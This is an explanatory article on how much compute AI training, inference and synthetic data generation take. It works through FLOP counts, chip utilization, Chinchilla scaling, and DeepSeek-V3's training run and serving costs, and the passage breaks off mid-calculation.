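# How much compute AI training, inference and synthetic data generation need, and how that need grows

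## What is counted: operations, tokens and chip time

A large language model is a program that continues text, one piece at a time, by doing arithmetic on a large set of stored numbers called parameters. Developers set these parameters by running the model on a large amount of text and adjusting them to improve its predictions. "Compute" means this arithmetic, and also the hardware that does it. AI companies use compute to train models, to run the finished models (inference), and to generate text for training other models (synthetic data). A single unit can measure all three uses because most of the arithmetic is much the same, as are the chips, which are mostly graphics processors (GPUs) made by Nvidia.

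Compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as the addition or multiplication of two numbers. The amount of compute a training run needs is given in FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP/s, just as distance is given in kilometres and speed in kilometres per hour. Nvidia's H100, a chip in wide use since 2023, peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. Some papers give amounts of compute as a rate multiplied by a time, which can be confusing. One "petaflop/s-day" is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

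The count also uses the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in the training run, D. Models read and write text in tokens, each often a word or part of a word.

### Two FLOP per parameter to run, six to train

The model represents each token as a list of numbers. In a forward pass (a token's trip through the model), each parameter multiplies one number from such a list, and the model adds the product to a running total. That is one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out this count for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

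Training adds a backward pass, which starts from the error in the prediction and works back through the layers. At each layer it needs two results. One is how the error depends on that layer's parameters, which gives the direction in which to change them. The other is how the error depends on the layer's inputs, without which the calculation could not continue to the layer before. Each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains. The backward pass therefore costs about 4N per token, and the two passes together 6N. The change to the parameters themselves comes only once per batch, often millions of tokens, and adds next to nothing. Over the whole run:

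training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Generating a 500-token answer takes 2 × 10⁹ × 500 = 10¹² FLOP, not counting the compute needed to read the question, so the model would have to write 120 million such answers to use as much compute as its training did. Since a model with N parameters needs 6N FLOP per training token and 2N per token in use, inference overtakes training once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training. Doubling the parameters doubles the compute needed for both training and inference, while doubling the training tokens affects only training. Doubling both quadruples the training compute.

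### What the rules leave out

Attention is the step in which the model combines each token with the tokens before it. It adds arithmetic between tokens to the arithmetic between tokens and parameters, and the amount added grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues put it at 2 × layers × context × width FLOP per token in the forward pass, where context is the number of tokens in view and width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Training triples this to 6 × layers × context × width, as it does the arithmetic with parameters. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, derives the same figure.

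For a transformer of the standard shape, the ratio of attention compute to the 2N term is context length ÷ (12 × width). With a width of 5,000, attention adds less than 2% at 1,000 tokens of context, equals the 2N term at 60,000 tokens, and is about 17 times as large at a million. Kaplan and colleagues trained mostly on 1,024-token contexts, so they could safely ignore attention. The GPT-3 paper also ignored it because it is typically under 10% of the total.

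Developers have since found ways to reduce the attention term. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI in which three out of four layers let each token attend only to a window of 4,096 tokens. Counting conventions also differ. The formula in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, gives twice as many attention operations as the CWM formula because it includes the half of the work that a model reading from left to right can skip. This matters little for short texts, but published figures for long-context work can differ for this reason alone.

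The other correction lowers the count. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters ("experts"), and the model sends each token through only a few of them. N should include only the active parameters, which are those used in the arithmetic for a given token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. With active parameters, 6ND gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using total parameters would give 7.2 × 10²⁵, over 21 times too much. The inactive parameters still take up memory.

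### From FLOP to chip-hours and dollars

No chip runs at its peak rate for long. It waits for data to arrive from memory or from other chips, and some of its work is overhead. Utilization is the share of peak FLOP/s that goes into the model's own calculation. With it, a FLOP count turns into time and money:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

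In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) use this formula with rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Recent prices have been near the top of that range or above it. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 the H100 rental price was $2.74 an hour in an index of actual rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

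On H100s at 40% utilization, the 1-billion-parameter model takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600), or about 84 chip-hours. At $2.74 per chip-hour, that costs $231.

A real run of this size suggests that 40% is optimistic without careful engineering. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, used 233 GPU-hours to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 32 billion tokens. At that rate, 20 billion tokens would take 146 GPU-hours and cost about $400. The code had no special optimizations and ran on Nvidia GH200s, whose GPU has roughly the H100's peak rate, so utilization was about 23%. A second 1-billion-parameter model of a different design took 272 GPU-hours on the same tokens, although 6ND gives both models the same number of FLOP.

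Large runs on H100s achieve higher utilization, since a few percentage points are worth a lot of money at that scale. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1. Olmo 3 falls in the same range, but Beam, which was trained on Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, does not.

| Run | Chip | Stage | Utilization | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | H100 | Training | 38–43% | *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* |
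| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | H100 | Pretraining | 43% | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | H100 | Pretraining | 41% | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Beam | GB300 | Pretraining, steady running | 21% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Beam | GB300 | Later training, 32,000-token context | 13.7% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Beam | GB300 | Later training, 512,000-token context | 7.7% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

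Pretraining here is the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Beam did slightly more useful work per chip than Olmo, about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s against 4.1 × 10¹⁴. Its utilization was only 21%, compared with Olmo's 41%, because Reflection measured it against a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, more than twice the H100's. The low long-context figures also need caution, because Reflection leaves attention out of its FLOP count. This hardly matters in pretraining, where attention was about 2% of the total, but at 512,000 tokens the chips presumably spent much of their time on attention, which the 7.7% figure excludes.

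Utilization also leaves out time lost to breakdowns. Beam's pretraining occupied 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million chip-hours, and recovered from 103 interruptions. Steps that were kept in the final model took up 77% of that time, and slow restarts lowered average utilization over the steps it ran to 18%. Multiplying the two shows that about 14% of the chips' peak capacity went into the final model. The 6ND count of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP gives a similar figure, 13% of peak capacity over the same period. An estimate of training cost based on utilization alone will therefore be too low.

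Reinforcement learning (RL), the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to a score, uses chips even less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilization for pretraining. For RL, their main text gives 5–20% and their appendix 1–10%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it is clearly lower than for pretraining. One cause is that some attempts run far longer than others. If training must wait for every attempt to finish, the chips that finish early sit idle, and *TIDE* (2026), a study of RL efficiency, found that this wasted up to 30% of GPU-hours. Towards the end, the chips still working also process fewer attempts at once, so they produce fewer tokens per second. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3's training chips spent 75% of their time waiting for data, even though generation and training ran at the same time.

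The same spending can buy very different amounts of calculation. At $2.74 an hour, $1,000 rents an H100 for 365 hours. At 40% utilization those hours yield 5.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and at 5% they yield 6.5 × 10¹⁹, an eighth as much. Failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs also lower utilization in experiments, so the share of a company's compute budget spent on each activity may differ from that activity's share of FLOP.

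### Where the three uses overlap

Inference begins with prefill, in which the model processes the whole input at once, followed by decoding, in which it generates the output one token at a time. Both stages take about 2N FLOP per token, but the same chip performs far fewer operations per second during decoding because it has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again at each step.

Generating synthetic data is inference done for the sake of training, so its compute can be counted under either. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) study one model rewriting documents to train another. They count 2 FLOP per rewriter parameter for each token read or written, in addition to the usual 6ND. If a second model with 1 billion parameters had rewritten all 20 billion tokens of the small example, it would have used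 4 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, raising total compute by two-thirds. This calculation also assumes that arithmetic limits the rewriter's speed, which Roberts and colleagues say is often true when it processes many short documents together.

The choice of unit can matter as much as the choice of category. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that Olmo 3's developers used 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate data and 1.49 million for the final training runs, a ratio of more than three to one. Estimated carbon emissions were nearly equal, at 675 tonnes for data generation and 647 for the training runs. The data came from older AMD chips, each counted as two GPUs, and each of those GPUs drew about 200 watts, compared with about 600 for an H100.

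RL mixes training and inference in a single run. The model writes its attempts at 2N FLOP per token, then learns from them at 6N, for a total of 8N. Some methods also run each attempt through a fixed reference copy of the model, which brings the total to 10N (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, 2026). On this count, writing the attempts takes a quarter of the arithmetic or less.

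RL is mostly training when counted in FLOP but mostly inference when counted in chip time. Beam's RL run used 3.9 to 5.4 chips to generate attempts for every chip used for training. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that RL used about five times as much compute for inference as for training on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, and about fourteen times as much on the 7-billion-parameter one. Slow decoding explains much of the difference between the two measures. Discarded attempts add to it, because generating them takes 2N FLOP per token but they never go through the 6N training step.

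## Pretraining: the DeepSeek-V3 run, counted

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's size, the number of training tokens, the type and number of chips, and the hours they ran. A reader can therefore estimate the training compute from the model's size and token count, then check the estimate against the chips used and their running time.

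V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The run used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on the whole cluster, and pretraining lasted about 54 days. To calculate the cost, DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

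| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context to 128,000 tokens | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (example answers, then RL) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pretraining accounts for 96% of the total, which excludes the research and experiments before the final run. At the October 2026 H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour, the total GPU hours would cost $7.6 million.

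### How hard the chips worked

Dividing the FLOP by the pretraining time gives the useful work of each chip:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2,664,000 × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

The H800 differs from the H100 mainly in its links to neighbouring chips, which carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900 (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). Its 64-bit arithmetic is also slower, but language models are not trained in that format. Its 16-bit peak is therefore the same as the H100's, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the training run averaged about 35% of that peak.

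That figure depends on how the training compute is counted and which peak speed is used. The 6ND rule ignores attention, and Zhao and colleagues put V3's full training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token for 4,096-token texts, against 222 billion from 6N. With their count, utilization rises to 39%. The choice of peak matters more. DeepSeek ran most of the matrix multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit number format that in theory doubles the chip's speed. Measured against the 8-bit peak, utilization was 17% by 6ND, or 20% with the fuller count.

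Rounding errors from 8-bit numbers can accumulate over a long run. DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. DeepSeek kept the more sensitive parts of V3, including attention and the output layer, in higher precision.

Communication between chips also lowered utilization. The experts of a mixture-of-experts model sit on different chips, so at every mixture-of-experts layer, each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. DeepSeek wrote a schedule in which a chip calculates on one part of a batch while another part is in transit. It also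 sent each token to at most four servers and reserved up to 20 of each chip's processing units for communication.

*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) measured the chip time this kind of design needs, using much smaller models. It made 100 comparisons between runs matched for model size, languages and training length. Models with 4 experts took 1.17 times as many GPU-hours as models with one, and models with 32 took 1.69 times as many, while utilization fell from 35.7% to 22.0%. A FLOP count based on active parameters therefore somewhat understates the chip time sparse models need. They can still need far less compute than dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Zhao and colleagues put Meta's dense 405-billion-parameter model at 2,448 billion FLOP per training token, nearly ten times V3's figure.

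V3's total pretraining hours are exactly 14.8 times the hours per trillion tokens, so DeepSeek may have calculated the total from the steady rate and left out any interruptions. The run had no rollbacks, according to the technical report, so any time left out may be small.

### The same count at smaller sizes

If 6ND is a good guide, runs of very different sizes should need about the same number of chip-hours per FLOP. Two research projects that used Nvidia GH200s, whose GPU has about the same 16-bit peak, can be used to check this. *LinMix* includes the 1-billion-parameter run described earlier and a 4-billion-parameter run. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of alignment during pretraining, gives hours for two more models.

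| Run | Tokens | 6ND (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Useful FLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LinMix*, 1 billion parameters | 32 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 233 | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 1.7 billion | 100 billion | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 790 | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| *LinMix*, 4 billion | 80 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ | about 1,700 | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 3 billion | 500 billion | 9.0 × 10²¹ | 6,300 | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ |
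| DeepSeek-V3, 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,664,000 | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |

From the first row to the last, the FLOP count rises about 17,000-fold and the chip-hours about 11,000-fold. Most of the gap between those two figures comes from the first run, which used its chips poorly. The other four runs differ by only about a quarter in useful work per chip, although the largest needed over 3,000 times as much compute as the smallest. The choice of N and D can change the chip-hours a run needs by factors of thousands, compared with tens of percent for good engineering.

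### How to split a compute budget

A developer with ten times the compute could train a model ten times larger on the same text, a model of the same size on ten times as much text, or something in between. The best split gives the lowest loss. For language models, loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

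Kaplan and colleagues, working mostly with small models, found in 2020 that loss falls along smooth power laws as model size, data and compute increase. They concluded that developers should use most new compute to train larger models. With ten times the compute, a model should be 5.5 times larger but train on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The field largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

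Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) overturned this result in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, for which they trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They traced the earlier error partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower this rate gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, so when they measured the loss partway through a long run, the learning rate was still high and the loss was worse than a short run with a schedule matched to its length would have reached. This made training on less data look less effective than it was.

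Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and picked out the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, which showed a clear minimum: too small a model could not use all the text, and too large a model saw too little of it. Finally, they fitted a formula, now widely known as the Chinchilla law, to the results of all the runs:

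L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since no model can fully predict what people write next. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of the penalties, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from fitting the formula to experiments.

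With compute fixed at C = 6ND, every increase in N must come with a matching cut in D. Raising N shrinks the size penalty and enlarges the data penalty. The loss is lowest where a small percentage change in N moves the two by equal amounts:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving gives

optimal N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and optimal D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

where ∝ means "grows in proportion to". If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so N and D each grow as the square root of compute. Ten times the parameters then calls for ten times the tokens, and the compute rises by their product, a hundredfold. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, the same step in size would have needed only about 23 times the compute.

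In their experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly equal exponents for N and D: 0.50 for both by the first method, 0.49 and 0.51 by the second, and 0.46 and 0.54 by the formula. By the first method, a 1-billion-parameter model needs 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOP and 20 billion tokens, while a 10-billion-parameter model needs 1.23 × 10²² FLOP and 205 billion tokens. Both need about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that became a rule of thumb.

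The ratio stays fixed only if α and β are equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the general case, in which tokens per parameter grow as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). If the optimal parameter count grows as C^0.46 and the token count as C^0.54, a hundredfold increase in compute would raise the ratio by about 45%. The ratio's value at a given budget is also uncertain. For 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the first method gives an optimum of 67 billion parameters, or roughly 20 tokens per parameter, while the formula gives 40 billion, or roughly 60 tokens per parameter.

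Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. Since it was a quarter of the size, it also needed much less compute to run.

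### Diminishing returns

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to runs on a public web dataset, with α and β set equal. The fit gives E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and α = β = 0.353, and the optimum is 19.6 tokens per parameter. With these constants, the formula predicts the following for models at the optimum.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
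|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.565 | |
| 1.2 × 10²² | 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.178 | 0.387 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 2.006 | 0.172 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.930 | 0.076 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute, from one row to the next, lowers the loss by less than half as much as the increase before it. The part of the loss above E shrinks as C^(−0.176), so ten times the compute removes a third of it, and halving it takes about 51 times the compute. The first hundredfold increase raises the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token by 47%, and the last raises it by 8%.

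A small fall in loss can still matter a lot to users. On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's loss was only about 0.08 lower than Gopher's, and even that may overstate the improvement, since Chinchilla's larger training set was more likely to contain some of the test text. Yet Chinchilla scored nearly eight percentage points higher on MMLU. The formula predicts how well a model guesses text, and better guesses help more on some tasks than on others.

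The last row is also well beyond the models used for the fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict larger ones, and the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs of a bend at high compute in their data, which would mean the best large models are smaller than the formula implies.

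### Far past 20 tokens per parameter

DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, 20 times the Chinchilla ratio of 20. By the fit above, the best dense model for the same 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have about 167 billion parameters and train on 3.3 trillion tokens. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the Chinchilla ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers train smaller models on more tokens than this ratio because smaller models are cheaper to run.

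For a mixture-of-experts model like V3, however, the size of the departure depends on which parameters are counted, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to dense models. V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens come to 400 per active parameter but only 22 per total parameter. Inactive experts still store some of what the model has learned, so the comparable dense model probably has a size between the active and total parameter counts. The ratio of 400 is therefore a poor measure of how far V3 is from the lowest possible loss, though it is a good measure of how little compute V3 needs to run relative to its training.

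The same pattern holds for later models with published sizes and token counts, including Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025), Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and V4-Flash and V4-Pro from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The table also includes Reflection's Beam.

| Model | Active / total parameters | Tokens | 6ND (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion / 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 400 | 22 |
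| Kimi K2 | 32 billion / 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 480 | 16 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion / 550 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 36 |
| Beam | 23.4 billion / 501 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,020 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion / 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2,460 | 113 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion / 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 670 | 21 |

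The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes an exception, a dense Nvidia model with 340 billion parameters trained on 9 trillion tokens, or 26 tokens per parameter. By 6ND, training it took 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than five times V3's total and nearly twice V4-Pro's.

Of the newer models in the table, Beam allows the fullest comparison with V3, because Reflection published its chip-hours as well as its token count. The two runs used almost the same number of FLOP, but Beam had a third fewer active parameters and trained on 60% more tokens. Despite its faster GB300 chips, Beam took 3.2 million chip-hours, compared with V3's 2.7 million. Each GB300 did about 37% more useful work than an H800 while running steadily, but restarts and lost steps outweighed that gain. The comparison is unfair to Beam if DeepSeek left interruptions out of its total.

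In DeepSeek's next generation, V4-Pro needed about three times V3's pretraining compute, which would take 7.9 million H800-hours at V3's rate of work, while V4-Flash needed about a quarter less than V3. Even so, the pretrained V4-Flash beat V3.2, a later version of V3 with the same number of parameters, on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's internal tests. DeepSeek credits better data, a more efficient design and improvements in training. The Chinchilla formula holds for a fixed combination of these, so it describes the effect of more compute with a given method, and its constants change when the method improves.

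Nvidia trained most of Nemotron 3 Ultra in a 4-bit number format, half the length of V3's. To measure the effect on quality, it switched copies of the model to 16-bit training at three points in the run. The 4-bit version's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than theirs.

Large runs can also go wrong in ways that a FLOP count does not predict. Nemotron 3 Ultra's loss began to climb after about 8 trillion tokens, and Nvidia traced the problem to a shortcut meant to speed up communication between chips. It removed the shortcut and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. The loss climbed again at around 16 trillion tokens, for reasons Nvidia could not establish. Its engineers went back to the 15-trillion mark, began lowering the learning rate early, and cut the planned length of the run to 20 trillion tokens. The model's ratio of 360 tokens per active parameter was therefore partly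 unplanned. DeepSeek also struggled with instability while training V4. One remedy made training about 20% slower while active, so DeepSeek set it to switch on only when the loss jumped.

Even the simple count can't be done for some of the largest open models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in 2026, has 2.78 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Each trillion training tokens would therefore take 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP, 2.8 times as much as for V3. But Nvidia's page for the model lists the size of its text training data as undisclosed, so the total compute is unknown.

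## Serving users: a day of DeepSeek's service

*Day 6*, a note from DeepSeek, covers 24 hours of traffic from the company's website, app and paid interface for programmers, starting at noon Beijing time on 27 February 2025. In that time V3 and R1, a reasoning model of the same size that DeepSeek built from V3, processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. This took an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips, compared with the 2,048 that trained V3. At the busiest time it took 278 servers, or 2,224 chips.

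### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user sends a 2,000-token document with a question about it. During prefill, the model processes all 2,000 tokens together, and attention in each layer calculates two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which determines how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and a value, which is the information passed to those later tokens. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they don't change as the text grows, and the service keeps them in memory in the KV cache.

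Prefill produces the first token of the answer, and decoding produces the rest. At each decoding step, the model processes only the newest token, combines it with the keys and values in the cache, picks the next token, and adds one more key and value per layer to the cache. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole text again at every step. For a 500-token answer, it would process over a million tokens instead of 2,500.

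Later requests can also reuse a cache. When the user asks a follow-up question, the new request begins with the same document and the first answer, and many requests from the same business begin with identical instructions. DeepSeek keeps old caches on disk and loads them when a new request starts with text the model has already processed. On the day in question, DeepSeek loaded caches for 342 billion of the 608 billion input tokens, or 56%, and the model processed the remaining 266 billion.

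### Why decoding leaves chips idle

Decoding is slow because the chip must fetch parameters from memory at every step. An H800 has 80 GB of memory and can read 3,352 GB a second, according to a comparison by LMSYS (2025), a research group that works on software for serving models. At its 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, it can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

Decoding for a single user comes nowhere near that. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, models a decoding step as two jobs that run at the same time, so that the slower one sets the pace. For a dense model on one chip, with short texts:

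reading time = bytes per parameter × N ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × N × requests ÷ FLOP/s

A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 GB at 16 bits. An H800 takes 6 milliseconds to read it from memory and 0.02 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling the chip's FLOP/s without increasing its memory bandwidth would not make it faster.

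The remedy is to serve many users together. The chip reads each parameter once per step and applies it to the newest token of every request in the batch. Reading time stays the same while arithmetic time grows, and the two are equal when

requests = bytes per parameter × FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

For an H800 this batch size is 295. It is the same at 8 bits, because the shorter format halves the data to be read and doubles the speed of arithmetic. Up to that point, extra users add almost no time, so 295 people get their tokens about as fast as one person would, and the chip time per token falls about 295-fold. Beyond it, a larger batch makes everyone wait longer without reducing the chip time per token. Prefill rarely has too few tokens to keep the chip busy, because a 2,000-token prompt lets the chip process 2,000 tokens each time it reads the parameters.

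Real savings are smaller than those calculated from the formula. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment with medical language models on Nvidia A800s, in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6. The cost would have fallen sixfold if it had come entirely from reading the parameters.

Operators can also use the idle arithmetic capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes two common methods. With chunked prefill, a chip processes part of another user's prompt while it waits on memory for decoding. With speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one step and keeps those that match its own predictions. Reading the parameters once can then produce several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding triples decoding throughput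 at a fixed batch size, but multiplies the throughput of the whole service by only 1.6 to 2 because it doesn't speed up prefill.

### The cache limits the batch

Users in a batch share the model's parameters, but each has a separate cache. Its total size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number × tokens × requests

The 2 stands for a key and a value. Attention runs in parallel units called heads, and head width is the number of entries in each key or value that a head stores. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, has 88 layers and 8 key-value heads of width 128. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per entry, it stores 2 × 88 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 360 KB, for each token. A 100,000-token conversation needs about 36 GB.

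This limits the batch in two ways. The model's parameters take 244 GB, so a server with eight H800s and 640 GB of memory has room for about 11 such conversations, compared with about 220 conversations of 5,000 tokens. The chips must also read every cache in full at each step. Erdil points out that with 100,000-token contexts, they spend more time reading caches than parameters once the batch exceeds seven requests. Beyond that point, reading time grows nearly as fast as output when users are added, so the cost per token levels off. At $2 per chip-hour, reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens.

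Mistral Large 2 saves memory by having 12 attention heads share each key-value head. Even so, its attention does only 12 operations per byte of cache read, while an H800 can do 295 in the time it takes to read a byte. Long conversations therefore use at most 4% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed, however large the batch.

DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed list per token and layer for all heads. Erdil puts V3's cache at about 60 KB per token, a sixth of Mistral's, although V3 has over five times as many parameters. But decoding takes about four times as much attention arithmetic as in an ordinary design. Because V3's 128 heads all work on the same compressed list, attention does about 256 operations per byte, close to the H800's 295. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) likewise finds that this design does over a hundred times more arithmetic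 per byte than standard attention. The usual claim that memory bandwidth limits decoding is therefore much weaker for models like V3. Erdil calculates that attention arithmetic often becomes their main constraint at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

### Enough users for every expert

Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic, but they need much larger batches because different tokens go to different experts. If V3 sent each token to 8 of its 256 experts at random, a batch of 10 requests would use 27% of the experts and a batch of 100 would use 96%, by Erdil's formula. Each token needs arithmetic on only 37 billion parameters, but the chips may have to read nearly all 671 billion, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains. On the simple count above, the break-even batch rises from 295 requests to about 5,350.

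V3's parameters take up 671 GB at 8 bits, which is more than one server can hold. DeepSeek spreads each copy used for decoding over 18 servers, or 144 chips. In every layer, each chip holds two of the 256 experts (or spare copies of busy ones), the expert that all tokens share, and a copy of the attention parameters. Prefill needs fewer chips to fill its batches, so DeepSeek runs it separately, in groups of four servers.

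DeepSeek reported that a decoding server produced about 14,800 tokens a second and each user received 20 to 22, so a server handled about 700 users at once. A group of 18 servers therefore had a batch of about 12,700 requests. As in training, DeepSeek splits each batch in two so that calculation and communication overlap. Each half had about 6,300 requests, a little above break-even. The average output token had 4,989 tokens of context, so the caches took up roughly 210 GB of each server's 640 GB of memory.

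A service with few users could not fill such batches, so it would pay more per token for the same model. Serving each user faster also costs more. In Erdil's model, V3 could serve each user at 116 tokens a second for $1.10 per million output tokens, assuming H100s at $2 an hour, short contexts and speculative decoding. At the same hourly price, DeepSeek's decoding servers cost about $0.30 per million output tokens, but each user got less than a fifth of that speed.

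### The day's compute, compared with training

V3 and R1 have 37 billion active parameters each, so the 2N rule gives

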